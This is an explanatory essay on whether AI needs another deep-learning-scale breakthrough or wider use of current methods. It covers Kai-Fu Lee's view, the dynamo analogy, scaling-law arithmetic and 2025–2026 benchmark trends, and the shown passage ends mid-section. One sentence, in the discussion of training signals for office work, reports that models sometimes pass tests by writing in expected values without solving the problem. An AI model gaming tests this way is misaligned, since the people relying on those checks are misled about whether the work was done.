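# Does AI need another breakthrough like deep learning, or wider use of the methods it has?

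## What is being asked, and the terms it turns on

People who work on artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether the field already has the methods it needs or must wait for another breakthrough on the scale of deep learning, the technique behind most of its progress since 2012. Some agree with the investor Kai-Fu Lee, who told a Quartz event in October 2018 that deep learning was the only breakthrough and everything after it was an application. Others credit larger models and a long series of small improvements. Still others think the field lacks another idea as big as deep learning, especially for robots.

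People disagree partly because they are answering different questions. A company that wants a help-desk chatbot, a laboratory planning a larger data centre and an engineer whose robot cannot empty a dishwasher may all ask whether AI "needs a breakthrough", and the right answer could differ for each. We need to define some terms to tell their questions apart.

### How the systems work

To make a program that can tell whether there is a cup on the table in a photograph of a kitchen, a programmer could write rules describing a cup (a round rim, a handle at the side). Much of AI worked this way for decades. In the 1970s, researchers asked doctors how they recognise bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules, according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the AI publication Transformer. The program could not include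 anything the doctors were unable to put into words.

A neural network uses arithmetic instead of the rules in the older programs. It consists of layers of simple units, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds the products and passes on a result. The network takes in the brightness values of the photograph and outputs a single number, the estimated chance that a cup is present.

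Training sets the network's weights, also called parameters. Suppose the network receives a photograph whose correct answer is 1, for "cup", and outputs 0.2. The training program calculates how the error *L* would change if each weight *w* changed slightly. It then moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error, to *w* − *η*·∂*L*/∂*w*, where *η* sets the step size. After many such corrections on many photographs, the network can also classify photographs that were not in the training set.

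Deep learning means training networks with many layers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the first layers of an image network may learn to detect edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers combine these into patterns such as faces. In the cup network, the middle layers might learn to detect rims and handles without a programmer specifying those features.

Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model. The cup network does at least one multiplication per weight for every photograph, and more for every correction, so the compute it needs grows with both the size of the network and the number of photographs. Researchers took a long time to see how much compute they would need. Jeffrey Dean (2022), in *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning*, recalls writing an undergraduate thesis in 1990 on training one network with sixty-four processors,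 believing this would be enough for more interesting problems. The field turned out to need about a million times the computing power of 1990, and machines that powerful began to arrive around 2008.

The transformer is a network design from 2017. For each word in its input, it computes how much the other words should count in interpreting that word, a mechanism called attention. In the sentence "She dropped the cup because it was hot," for example, the interpretation of "it" can draw heavily on "cup".

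A large language model (LLM) is a very large network, nearly always a transformer, that predicts the next piece of text. Given "She dropped the cup because it was", it assigns a probability to every possible continuation, high for "hot" and low for "Tuesday". Catherine Thorbecke writes in *The next AI race exposes the limits of language* (The Straits Times, 2026) that LLMs underpin the vast majority of current AI investment.

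Pre-training is the first and broadest stage of an LLM's training, in which the model learns to predict the next word in billions or trillions of examples. Nobody has to label the examples, because the next word in the text is the answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

Reinforcement learning usually comes later and works by trial and error, with a score that rewards success. A developer can ask the model how many cups are left when eight of a dozen break, let it try many times, and reward the attempts that end in 4. A robot can learn to lift a cup in the same way, though each attempt takes seconds of real time and may break the cup.

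Scaling means improving a model by using more compute, data and parameters with broadly the same method. A reasoning system is an LLM trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to write out intermediate steps before it answers, which uses more compute per answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from such later-stage training and from compute at the time of use, and less from model size alone. This shift already makes it harder to distinguish a new method from more of the same.

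### Three questions that often travel as one

The deployment question is whether putting AI to useful work today requires new science. The growth question is whether AI systems need new science to keep becoming more capable. The human-level question is whether it takes new science to build a machine that matches people in every area, or a robot that can do the chores in a house it has never seen.

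In practice, the answer differs for deployment and growth. Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which asks a panel of experts every five years where the field stands, published its third report in November 2026. Constantin (2026) writes in *Stanford AI100 report* that the study's chair, the Oxford professor Michael Wooldridge, said millions of people now use general-purpose AI tools every day. The panel also finds that scaling is running short of good new data and affordable compute, and it expects the next advances to come from "smarter algorithms", more compact models and longer reasoning. These findings suggest that deployment does not need another breakthrough and that growth may well need one, although "smarter algorithms" could mean one large idea or many modest ones. The answer on deployment also depends on whether one counts users or returns,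 since the panel judges that AI is "not yet paying its way".

Scott Alexander takes a different pair of positions in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026). A paradigm, in this debate, is the basic method on which most of a field builds. Alexander observes that LLMs still get better results as they are scaled up, and that laboratories don't need a new paradigm while this lasts. He grants, for the sake of argument, that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose name for AI with the full range of human ability, will need one. The two positions are compatible because the first is about further growth for now and the second is about reaching human-level AI.

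Robots show most clearly that the question of deployment is separate from the question of human-level AI. Industrial robots have worked for years on assembly lines, where engineers control the surroundings. Kitchens and offices, as Dean notes, are full of unexpected obstacles, slips and breakages. In early 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still listed housework among the things that general-purpose AI could not do through a robot. A factory owner can reasonably believe both that the robots on sale are good enough for the factory and that nobody yet knows how to build one for the home.

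Deployment may not be the easiest of the three questions, so someone can think it needs new science without thinking that everything else does. The same safety report finds that current techniques can lower the rate of failures such as invented facts and faulty code, but not to the level that many high-stakes uses require. A hospital director could accept that models will keep getting better at hard problems with present methods, and still think she can't let one prescribe drugs until someone finds a new way to make it reliable.

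Some people give one answer to the whole question. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote in November 2026 that models are now intelligent enough to far outdo people in all fields, but still lack "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation" (Raj, 2026, *Superintelligence is arriving*). Wang runs a laboratory with a stake in that being true. The progress he cites is in mathematics, coding and cybersecurity, and none of it is evidence about household chores. The question about human-level AI has two halves, intellectual tasks and physical ones. Evidence about one half should not settle the other, because a system may help prove theorems and still be no use at loading a dishwasher.

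### What would count as another deep learning

A breakthrough is, roughly, a new method that makes possible a range of tasks earlier methods could not do. Part of the dispute is how wide that range must be. There are at least three ways to test whether a later advance is comparable to deep learning, and each gives a different count of such advances over the same history.

One can ask whether the method made new tasks possible. Deep learning did, since it succeeded on problems, such as recognising objects in photographs, where hand-written rules had made little progress. Reasoning systems look like another case: in 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, at the level of a human gold medallist. But *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research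 Institute (MIRI), reports that on certain benchmarks a model without the reasoning step would need about ten times as much training compute to do equally well. If so, reasoning made those benchmark results much cheaper, but more spending on training could have achieved them without it. Whether reasoning opened new tasks then depends on whether "new" means that earlier methods could not do them at any price, or only that they could not do them at a price anyone would pay. Under the stricter definition, deep learning itself might not qualify, because, according to Dean, the neural networks of 1990 mainly lacked a faster computer.

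A stricter test is whether the new method replaced its predecessors across many fields. Deep learning passes this test too, and there is a good case that the transformer does. Its designers built it for language, and by 2021 Dean could cite growing evidence that it was also useful for images, video, speech and protein folding. But a transformer is still a deep network trained by the same small corrections, so it doesn't qualify for anyone who counts only changes in the basic method. Reasoning systems fail the replacement test because they are LLMs with additional training and did not replace the underlying method.

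Replacement also measures where researchers went, which is not quite the same as which method was better. *Study of 7.2 million papers* (Popular AI, 2026) describes an October 2026 preprint in which Beichen Lu, Honglin Bao and colleagues examined computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025. Their results suggest that a major breakthrough can draw so much attention to the winning approach that the variety of ideas available for the next breakthrough shrinks. This is a hypothesis about how science works, and it is not evidence that transformers have reached a technical limit. If it holds, a rival method could lose because too few people work on it.

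The remaining test is hindsight, since a breakthrough of this size may be recognisable only years later. Neural networks are an example. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed an early one, the perceptron, in the late 1950s, but by 1971 hand-coded rules had crowded out the approach, according to the publication Transformer. Networks fell from favour again in the 1990s, and Quartz describes them as still a fringe idea just before 2012. Language models also surprised experts. According to SVVN's *Báo cáo của Đại học Stanford*, a Vietnamese news report on AI100, a 2021 report doubted that AI would acquire common-sense reasoning, and LLMs overturned that expectation. The SVVN article also quotes Wooldridge as saying that nobody foresaw their success.

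By the standard of hindsight, the next deep learning could already be in a 2024 paper that few people have read, so this test can never rule out a breakthrough in the present. A historian can accept that, but someone who must decide this year whether to pay for a larger data centre or a research group has to use either the new-tasks standard, which is looser, or the replacement standard, which is stricter.

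### Dates from 2012 to November 2026

- **2012.** A University of Toronto team wins the ImageNet image-recognition challenge with a neural network.
- **2017.** Researchers at Google publish the transformer.
- **October 2018.** Kai-Fu Lee says that AI has had one breakthrough.
- **2022.** OpenAI releases ChatGPT, a chatbot built on an LLM, five years after the transformer.
- **2024.** The Nobel Prizes in Physics and Chemistry both recognise work connected with AI, as Smith (2026), in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*, notes. Late in the year OpenAI releases its first reasoning model.
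- **2025.** AI systems reach gold-medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist and a critic of reliance on LLMs, leaves the company; his start-up, AMI Labs, works on world models, which are learned models that predict how a situation will change, including in response to actions.
- **September 2026.** OpenAI announces that its AI agents have resolved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*.
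- **10 November 2026.** AI100 publishes its third report.
- **20 November 2026.** Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, claims a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, and says that he found it with the company's model Claude. He releases it as some 17 million lines of code for Lean, software that checks every step of a proof.
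- **21 November 2026.** The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative endorse the proof of the classical conjecture, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).
- **27 November 2026.** By this date Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has completed a series of independent technical checks, and the proof has passed all the main ones, Inc. Russia reports. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize of $1 million for a solution, has not yet recognised the problem as solved.

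## The view that one breakthrough is being applied

Kai-Fu Lee, who trained as a speech-recognition researcher, ran Google's business in China and then became a venture capitalist in Beijing, told a Quartz audience on 9 October 2018 that AI had seen a single breakthrough, deep learning. The achievements making headlines, such as diagnosing cancer and beating people at Go and chess, were "mere applications" of it, he said. He told the audience not to expect "a renaissance age with a zillion discoveries", and according to Quartz, he expected deep learning to remain the field's biggest breakthrough for years.

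### From discovery to implementation

In *The Four Waves of A.I.*, Lee (2018) writes that AI has moved from an era of discovery to an era of implementation. In the era of discovery, the few researchers who could find a working method had the advantage. Once the method is public, the advantage passes to whoever applies it fastest and has the most data. The essay is adapted from Lee's book *AI Superpowers*, published two weeks earlier, which gives the fuller argument.

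One of Lee's examples is a bank that trains a network on thousands of past loans to learn which borrowers are likely to default. A rival bank can use the same published method. Its predictions will be better if it has more loan records, and it will get those predictions sooner if its engineers quickly clean the records and connect the network to the loan desk. A brilliant researcher would add little. Fortune's (2018) review of the book reports Lee's view that engineers in this era need to be competent but not geniuses. Lee told Zuckerman, in *Kai-Fu Lee on the Power of A.I. to Transform Humanity*, that a smart computer-science engineer could learn deep learning in weeks, or months at most.

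Lee used this argument to compare the United States, which in his view had better researchers, with China, which had more data, hard-working entrepreneurs and plenty of capital. In an interview with IEEE Spectrum, he named speed, execution, capital and data as the things that now mattered. At a technology conference held by Fortune (2018) in November, he said the race was over "who can implement faster and better not who can invent better". Lee's firm invested in Chinese companies that apply AI, so he stood to gain if investors believed him.

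Lee held that deploying AI needed no new science, but that human-level AI would take "dozens of big breakthroughs". The field had managed one in 60 years, he writes in the same essay. He was vaguer on whether AI could keep growing more capable without new ideas, saying only that "for now, at least" the centre of activity had moved from laboratories to applications. He included robots that wash dishes or pick fruit among the applications to come, although he thought they would be the hardest.

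### What electric motors did for factories

Lee's favourite comparison for AI was electricity, which economists call a general-purpose technology because it spreads through many industries and prompts further inventions in each. If AI is like that, most of its value will come from years of adapting it to particular kinds of work rather than from improving the core method.

The best-known evidence comes from Paul David, an economist at Stanford. In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, David (1990) tried to explain why productivity was growing so slowly while computers and other new technologies were arriving, and found a precedent in electric power. In an earlier version of the argument, David (1989) remarks that an observer in 1900 might well have seen dynamos "everywhere but in the economic statistics".

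The electric lamp and the first power stations date from 1879 to 1881. Some twenty years later, according to the newsletter Faster, Please!, only 3 percent of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in factories. According to *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an online summary of David's article, the motors' share reached about half around 1920, and the large gain in productivity came in the early 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations.

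Much of the delay came from the buildings. In a steam-powered factory, one big engine turned long overhead shafts, and the machines that needed the most power had to stand near it. At first, owners who switched to electricity replaced the steam engine with an electric one and kept everything else. Productivity barely improved, as History News Network recounts. The gains came with the unit drive, in which every machine has its own small motor. Buteau explains that this made the shafts unnecessary, so a factory could be a light, single-storey building with the machines arranged in the order of the work. Workers could now start and stop their own machines, so they needed more training and different contracts. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, find that the new kind of factory saved on buildings and equipment as well as labour, and they credit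 it with the surge in American manufacturing productivity after the First World War.

This history supports Lee's main point, that a technology can be available for decades before it brings economic benefits. It gives less support to the view that application is routine work, because application in this sense includes a lot of invention. Somebody had to think of the unit drive, and Lee himself told Zuckerman that people had to invent air conditioners and refrigerators before they could make full use of electricity.

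Lee also expected AI to spread in years where electricity took decades, because engineers can reach it over the internet and build on each other's open code. That removes the wait for a power grid. But factory owners who already had electric motors still had to rebuild their factories around them. Similarly, an insurer that can rent a model today may need years to reorganise its claims department. David warned that the parallel between the dynamo and the computer has many limits if taken literally, and the same caution applies to AI.

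### The claim that office work needs only data

Frank Chen of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz said in 2017 that if all AI research stopped that day, companies would still have at least 20 years of useful work applying the techniques they already knew (World Economic Forum, *Why AI is entering its golden age*).

The strongest current version of this view comes from two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken. In 2025 they told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, that existing algorithms could automate white-collar work, "provided you have enough of the right kinds of data". Bricken expected this within five years, even if developers had to "hand spoon every single task to the model". They meant this as a minimum that would hold even if no one had another good idea, and neither of them thought research was stalling.

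Their argument rests on several premises, most of them empirical. One is that reinforcement learning can bring a language model up to expert level wherever there is a clear signal of success, such as the known answer to a mathematics problem. Douglas said in 2025 that this had been shown conclusively only for mathematics and competitive programming. Patel objected that a Tsinghua University study had found that models without this training could solve the same problems if they had enough tries, which would mean that the training only makes existing abilities more reliable. Douglas replied that the study probably used little reinforcement learning compared with the training of the original models, and that DeepMind's programs for Go and chess had learned to play better than any human from the win-or-lose signal alone. Bricken added that reliability matters a great deal in itself, because a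 real task offers so many possible wrong actions. He is surely right about office work, since an employer has little use for an assistant who gets the accounts right once in fifty attempts.

Ordinary office work is much less certain to provide a clean training signal. A program passes or fails its tests, but there is no such test for whether an essay is good, and Douglas thought a model would help win a Nobel Prize before it wrote a novel worthy of a Pulitzer. Tests can also mislead, because models sometimes pass them by writing in the expected values without solving the problem. Longer tasks can be easier to judge, for example by whether a website made money, but they give feedback rarely, and a model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. Douglas proposed first training models on recordings of people at work, ideally "every screen in America", so that they would succeed often enough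 to improve.

No such collection of recordings existed when he said this, so the premise that developers can get the data is partly a prediction that employers, employees and privacy law will allow it. Programming had an advantage because so much code was already public. Douglas also pointed out that tax work, unlike software, had no standard test of real tasks, which makes progress in it hard to measure.

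The cost premise is mostly arithmetic. Suppose 10,000 people in one occupation earn $50,000 each, or $500 million a year. If it costs $100 million to record their work and train a model, and the model then takes over a fifth of that work, employers recover the money in a year, leaving aside the cost of running the model. In an occupation of 200 people, recovering it would take fifty years. The argument is strong for large occupations and weak for small ones, unless skills carry over from one to the next. Douglas and Bricken were thinking of total wages across occupations. Mechanize, a start-up that builds simulated workplaces for training models, puts American wages at about $18 trillion a year in an announcement that Zvi quotes in *You Better Mechanize*. The same announcement lists Douglas and Patel among the company's investors.

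The remaining premise is that separately trained skills add up to a job. Patel asked on the podcast whether developers would have to build a practice environment for every skill, which could mean a decade of training skills one at a time. Douglas called this a question of efficiency, in which developers weigh the cost of people's time against the cost of letting the model try more often. Patel returned to the subject in December in *What are we scaling?* (2025). By then, a supply chain of companies was building environments to teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argued that this effort would be doomed if a humanlike learner were close, since such a learner could pick up Excel on the job. This is a good objection to people who expect such a learner soon and still pay for this training. It is a weaker objection to Douglas and Bricken's minimum claim, which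 assumes that no such learner arrives and that the training is worth the money anyway.

One part of the claim cannot be tested as it stands. If a model trained on a million hours of accounting still can't do an accountant's job, a supporter can always reply that the data were of the wrong kind. To test it, someone would have to name the occupation, the data and the budget in advance. Until then, the claim is most credible for tasks whose results a computer can check, and unsettled for whole jobs.

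Some researchers have come to share Lee's view. Louis Castricato was in his eighth year of studying LLMs when he decided that the fundamental research was over. "Now it's just applications," he says in AsiaOne's *Top developers are pivoting from chatbots to physical AI* (2026), an Associated Press report from June. He left his doctorate at Brown University and, instead of building applications of LLMs, founded Overworld, a start-up that works on world models for video games. He is only one researcher, and he has a new company to promote, but his choice shows that someone can agree with Lee about LLMs and still decide to look for another method.

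### Whether language models refute Lee

The transformer paper was more than a year old when Lee spoke at the Quartz event. At the start of 2020, in Project Syndicate's *The Art of AI*, he wrote that abilities such as natural-language understanding, common-sense reasoning, planning, and learning from a small number of examples would take "a string of advances on the scale of, or greater than, deep learning". Within three years ChatGPT was holding conversations on almost any subject, and LLMs now do much of what he listed, though unevenly.

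This puts Lee's two claims in conflict. If those abilities did require an advance as large as deep learning, there has been a second breakthrough and his count of one is out of date. If the transformer and everything built on it were only applications of deep learning, his count is still right, but he was wrong about what the abilities required. He could resolve the conflict by denying that LLMs have the abilities at all, and he once came close to this when he said that they give "an incredible pretence of logical reasoning, even common sense". But he immediately added that they solve real problems, and deployment requires only that, even if the reasoning is a pretence.

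Lee can fairly point out that the transformer is still a deep network, but the practical side of his argument has held up less well. In 2018 he described AI as narrow, saying that a system for approving loans could not manage investments, so each new use needed its own data and training. In February 2024 he told The Economic Club of New York (2024) that this need to retrain for every domain had "plagued" AI, that generative AI had overcome it, and that generative AI was the most important technology revolution in human history. Generative AI could be that important and still be an application of deep learning, just as the car might be called an application of the combustion engine. But a company that assumed in 2018 that the known methods determined which products were possible would have been badly wrong by 2022.

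Lee's forecast that China would lead also came into doubt. The Wire China later quoted Arun Sundararajan, a critic of the forecast, as saying that it "certainly seems to have been premature". The shift to LLMs was probably part of the reason. Lee had counted on the data that users label as they browse and buy, which is valuable for training a narrow system to predict purchases. An LLM learns mainly from unlabelled text, so that advantage mattered less, and research skill and computing power mattered more.

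### What Lee has said since

By January 2024 Lee was running 01.AI, a start-up that trains LLMs. On a panel at Davos, he said he expected scaling to bring diminishing returns but saw no plateau, and that his company had improved on existing models by adjusting the data, training and infrastructure. Yann LeCun, on the same panel, argued that LLMs were running out of data and that the field was "missing some essential science". "Yann is always right!" Lee answered, according to a machine-made transcript from the World Economic Forum. But he said a start-up should pursue the value still available in text models, while universities and large companies could make the discoveries and "then we'll follow".

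That is sensible advice for one company, but a whole field can't follow it, because someone has to make the discoveries. Lee seems to accept this. He told the New York audience that the next innovation was much more likely to come from researchers, students and entrepreneurs than from any large company, which was part of his case for open models like those his company released. In March he complained about LLM start-ups "run by researchers who care only about making a great model", Fortune (2024) reported.

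Lee speaks most directly about transformers in an interview with the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, released in May 2026. According to the summary published with *Machine Learning and Speech Recognition with Kai-Fu Lee* (2026), he was surprised by how far scaling transformers and reinforcement learning had come, and he expected AI to do work worthy of a Nobel Prize within three to four years. He advised doctoral students either to work with a company that has the computers or to invent the next breakthrough beyond transformers. He worded the second option as "go invent the next thing," according to a profile that accompanies *Kai Fu Lee* (2018), the transcript of an older talk.

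The interview also suggests how strict Lee's standard for a breakthrough was in 2018, when he counted only one. As a student in the 1980s, he built a speech recogniser for a vocabulary of about a thousand words. Most of the project he worked on relied on hand-written expert rules, and his supervisor disagreed with his statistical approach but let him try it. Lee started with hidden Markov models, which IBM was already using and which treat speech as a chain of states with a probability for each step. He added a better way of representing sound, a way to model how neighbouring sounds change each other, and word statistics to predict the next word. Accuracy rose from the 80-percent range to 96 percent. He told Mitchell that people saw this as a big breakthrough at the time, but he did not include it in his 2018 count.

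In August 2026, at the launch of another book, Lee included ChatGPT among the breakthroughs that AI models could not have come up with, according to Beijing Daily's *When AI Is Smarter Than Humans, What Can Humans Still Do?* (2026). Either he counts more breakthroughs than he did in 2018, or he now uses the word as loosely as people once did when describing his thesis.

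## The view that scale and small improvements are enough

People who credit scale hold that AI grows more capable as developers add compute, data and many modest refinements, so progress doesn't require another idea as large as deep learning. Whether ChatGPT was a breakthrough or an application matters less to them. They mainly claim that AI will keep improving this way, although some also expect the same methods to produce human-level AI.

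### The Bitter Lesson

The best-known source of this view is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation" work best in the end, by a large margin.

Sutton explained this by the falling price of computing. If a researcher has two years to improve a chess program and her computer's speed will not change, her best approach is to build in what grandmasters know. Over ten years, though, the same money buys a far faster computer, and a program that uses it simply to search more positions will overtake hers. Sutton saw this pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Kai-Fu Lee's student project, in which statistics beat hand-written expert rules, also fits the pattern.

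The essay is a good argument for preferring methods that can use more compute. It doesn't show that the field already has all such methods it needs, because people had to invent neural networks and learn to train them before extra compute could help. Sutton himself doubts that LLMs are the right thing to scale. He told Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that they imitate what people write, whereas he wants systems that learn from their own experience.

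Laboratory leaders are more confident. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Patel in February 2026 that he still held a hypothesis he wrote down in 2017 and called the "big blob of compute". According to this hypothesis, clever techniques matter far less than a few factors, including raw compute, the quantity and quality of data, the length of training, and a training goal that keeps working at larger scale.

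Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gives a similar account in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A developer builds a large computer, trains a model on it to predict a very large body of data, and then draws out the model's abilities with prompting, further training or reinforcement learning. Pachocki thinks these later techniques mostly harness intelligence that the prediction stage has already produced. Both companies raise enormous sums to buy compute, which gives them a reason to say this.

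### How a scaling law works

The main technical evidence for the view is scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of its training data. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gives probability *p* to the token that actually comes next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, which is 0.69 when *p* is a half and 2.30 when *p* is a tenth. The model's overall loss is the average over all the tokens in a large text.

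Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, proposed this formula:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss an ideal predictor would still have. It is above zero because text is never fully predictable. For example, the next word after "She dropped the cup because it was" could be "hot" or "wet". *A*/*N*ᵅ is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and *B*/*D*ᵝ is the extra loss from limited data.

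To find the five constants, Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, ranging from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They then chose the values that best fit the losses they observed: *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

For a model with 10 billion parameters (*N*) trained on 200 billion tokens (*D*), the model-size term is 406.4 divided by 10 billion to the power 0.34, which is about 2,512. That gives 0.162. The data term, calculated in the same way, is 0.281, so the predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.162 + 0.281, or 2.13. Training compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, so making both the model and the data ten times larger takes a hundred times the compute.

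| Parameters | Tokens | Compute (first row = 1) | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1 | 0.162 | 0.281 | 2.13 |
| 100 billion | 200 billion | 10 | 0.074 | 0.281 | 2.05 |
| 10 billion | 2 trillion | 10 | 0.162 | 0.148 | 2.00 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 100 | 0.074 | 0.148 | 1.91 |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 10,000 | 0.034 | 0.077 | 1.80 |

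A hundred times the compute lowers the loss from 2.13 to 1.91. The geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the right token rises from about 12 percent to 15 percent. This small improvement removes half of the loss above the floor *E*. The next hundredfold increase halves the remainder, lowering the loss by only 0.11. If the formula holds, developers can count on improvement, but each equal reduction in loss will take much more compute than the last.

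The same research produced a good example of the modest refinements that this view relies on. It implied that developers should increase parameters and training data at the same rate, with about 20 tokens for each parameter. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), earlier flagship models such as GPT-3 had only one or two. Hoffmann and colleagues kept the existing method but used the new ratio to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. It outperformed Gopher, a model four times its size trained with the same amount of compute.

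The constants are less certain than they look. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) reconstructed part of the data, repeated the fit and got different values. With the new values, the floor is 1.82, and the hundredfold increase lowers the loss from 2.13 to 1.96 instead of 1.91.

Extrapolation is a bigger problem for anyone planning a very large model. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula described the original data well when researchers fit it to all the runs. But when they fit it only to the smaller runs, its predictions for larger ones got worse as the gap in compute grew. The formula is therefore least reliable when a developer uses it to predict the effect of a hundred times more compute.

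### From lower loss to useful work

The formula predicts a model's loss, but it does not predict the abilities customers pay for. Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens matter little. A model can get better at predicting the routine words of a contract and still get the sum owed wrong.

Small gains can also matter a lot. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a single mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 95 percent of the time will finish the task 36 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it will finish 82 percent of the time. A slight improvement in prediction may therefore make a useless agent worth paying for, though it may also make no difference that a customer would notice.

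OpenAI's own figures show how hard it is to predict which abilities will appear as loss falls. The company measures loss on a fixed sample of its own code that is kept out of training, so its numbers are not comparable with those in the table. GPT-3.5, at a loss of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of written-out reasoning. Below 0.8, Pachocki writes, "transformative capabilities" appeared in cybersecurity and mathematics. He stresses that it was not clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at those levels. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that he expects more of them between 0.70 and 0.68, but that OpenAI does not know what they will be.

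A model can also become more intelligent and less useful at the same time. In *AI #197*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz found GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's latest model in early December 2026, cleverer than its predecessors but worse in many practical ways, and he kept using Claude Opus 5.5 for most of his work. This is one user's judgement, but the best models are also uneven more generally. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress* reports that AI models now do better than the human baseline on doctoral-level science questions, yet a top model reads an analogue clock correctly only 50.1 percent of the time.

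### The record of 2025 and 2026

Supporters can point to almost two years in which measured ability kept rising while the basic method stayed the same. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score rose from 142 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch puts the trend since September 2024 at about 14 points a year. The points have no meaning outside the index, so they are better evidence of steady progress than of its value.

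Progress on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch's set of research-level mathematics problems, was much more sudden. When the set launched in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5 percent. In June 2026 Epoch issued a corrected set of 43 problems, after finding errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that by September GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on the corrected set and then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated. The two scores come from different sets, but the corrections cannot explain such a large rise.

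METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. It calls this the model's 50 percent time horizon. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR put the horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which was released about nine months later. It calculated that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024.

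In March METR corrected the statistical model behind these numbers, which lowered the values for recent systems by up to 20 percent. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Because the test can no longer reliably measure the best models, the series can't show whether the trend has continued since.

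The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tidy tasks over the messier tasks of real work, because a program must be able to mark each one as passed or failed. He compared METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google have released on AI use inside their own companies, where models handled much shorter tasks than on the chart. From June to October 2026, the length of real research task that OpenAI's systems could complete 80 percent of the time also grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted. The comparison is not conclusive, because it covers a few months of data from two companies and staff may hand over harder work as models improve. But it is a strong reason not to treat a benchmark trend as a forecast of useful work. It is weaker evidence against the claim that ability keeps rising, since Naam's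 data also show growth.

In November, OpenAI released the pretraining losses of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of METR fitted two straight lines to these losses in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) described this as rare evidence from a closed laboratory that pretraining, the first stage of training, still brings gains.

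The sevenfold acceleration is good evidence against a plateau, but weaker evidence about the cause. Under a scaling law, multiplying compute by the same factor every year brings a smaller fall in loss each time. The acceleration therefore suggests a very large jump in compute, better methods, or both. Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI credits it mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation. That explanation doesn't separate research from compute, so a major new idea could have contributed.

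### Reasoning models, claimed by both sides

OpenAI's figures show that its models' loss hardly changed between 2023 and 2025, yet in that time AI systems went from struggling with school mathematics to gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz infers from the data that most of the gains in those years came from later stages of training and from reasoning models.

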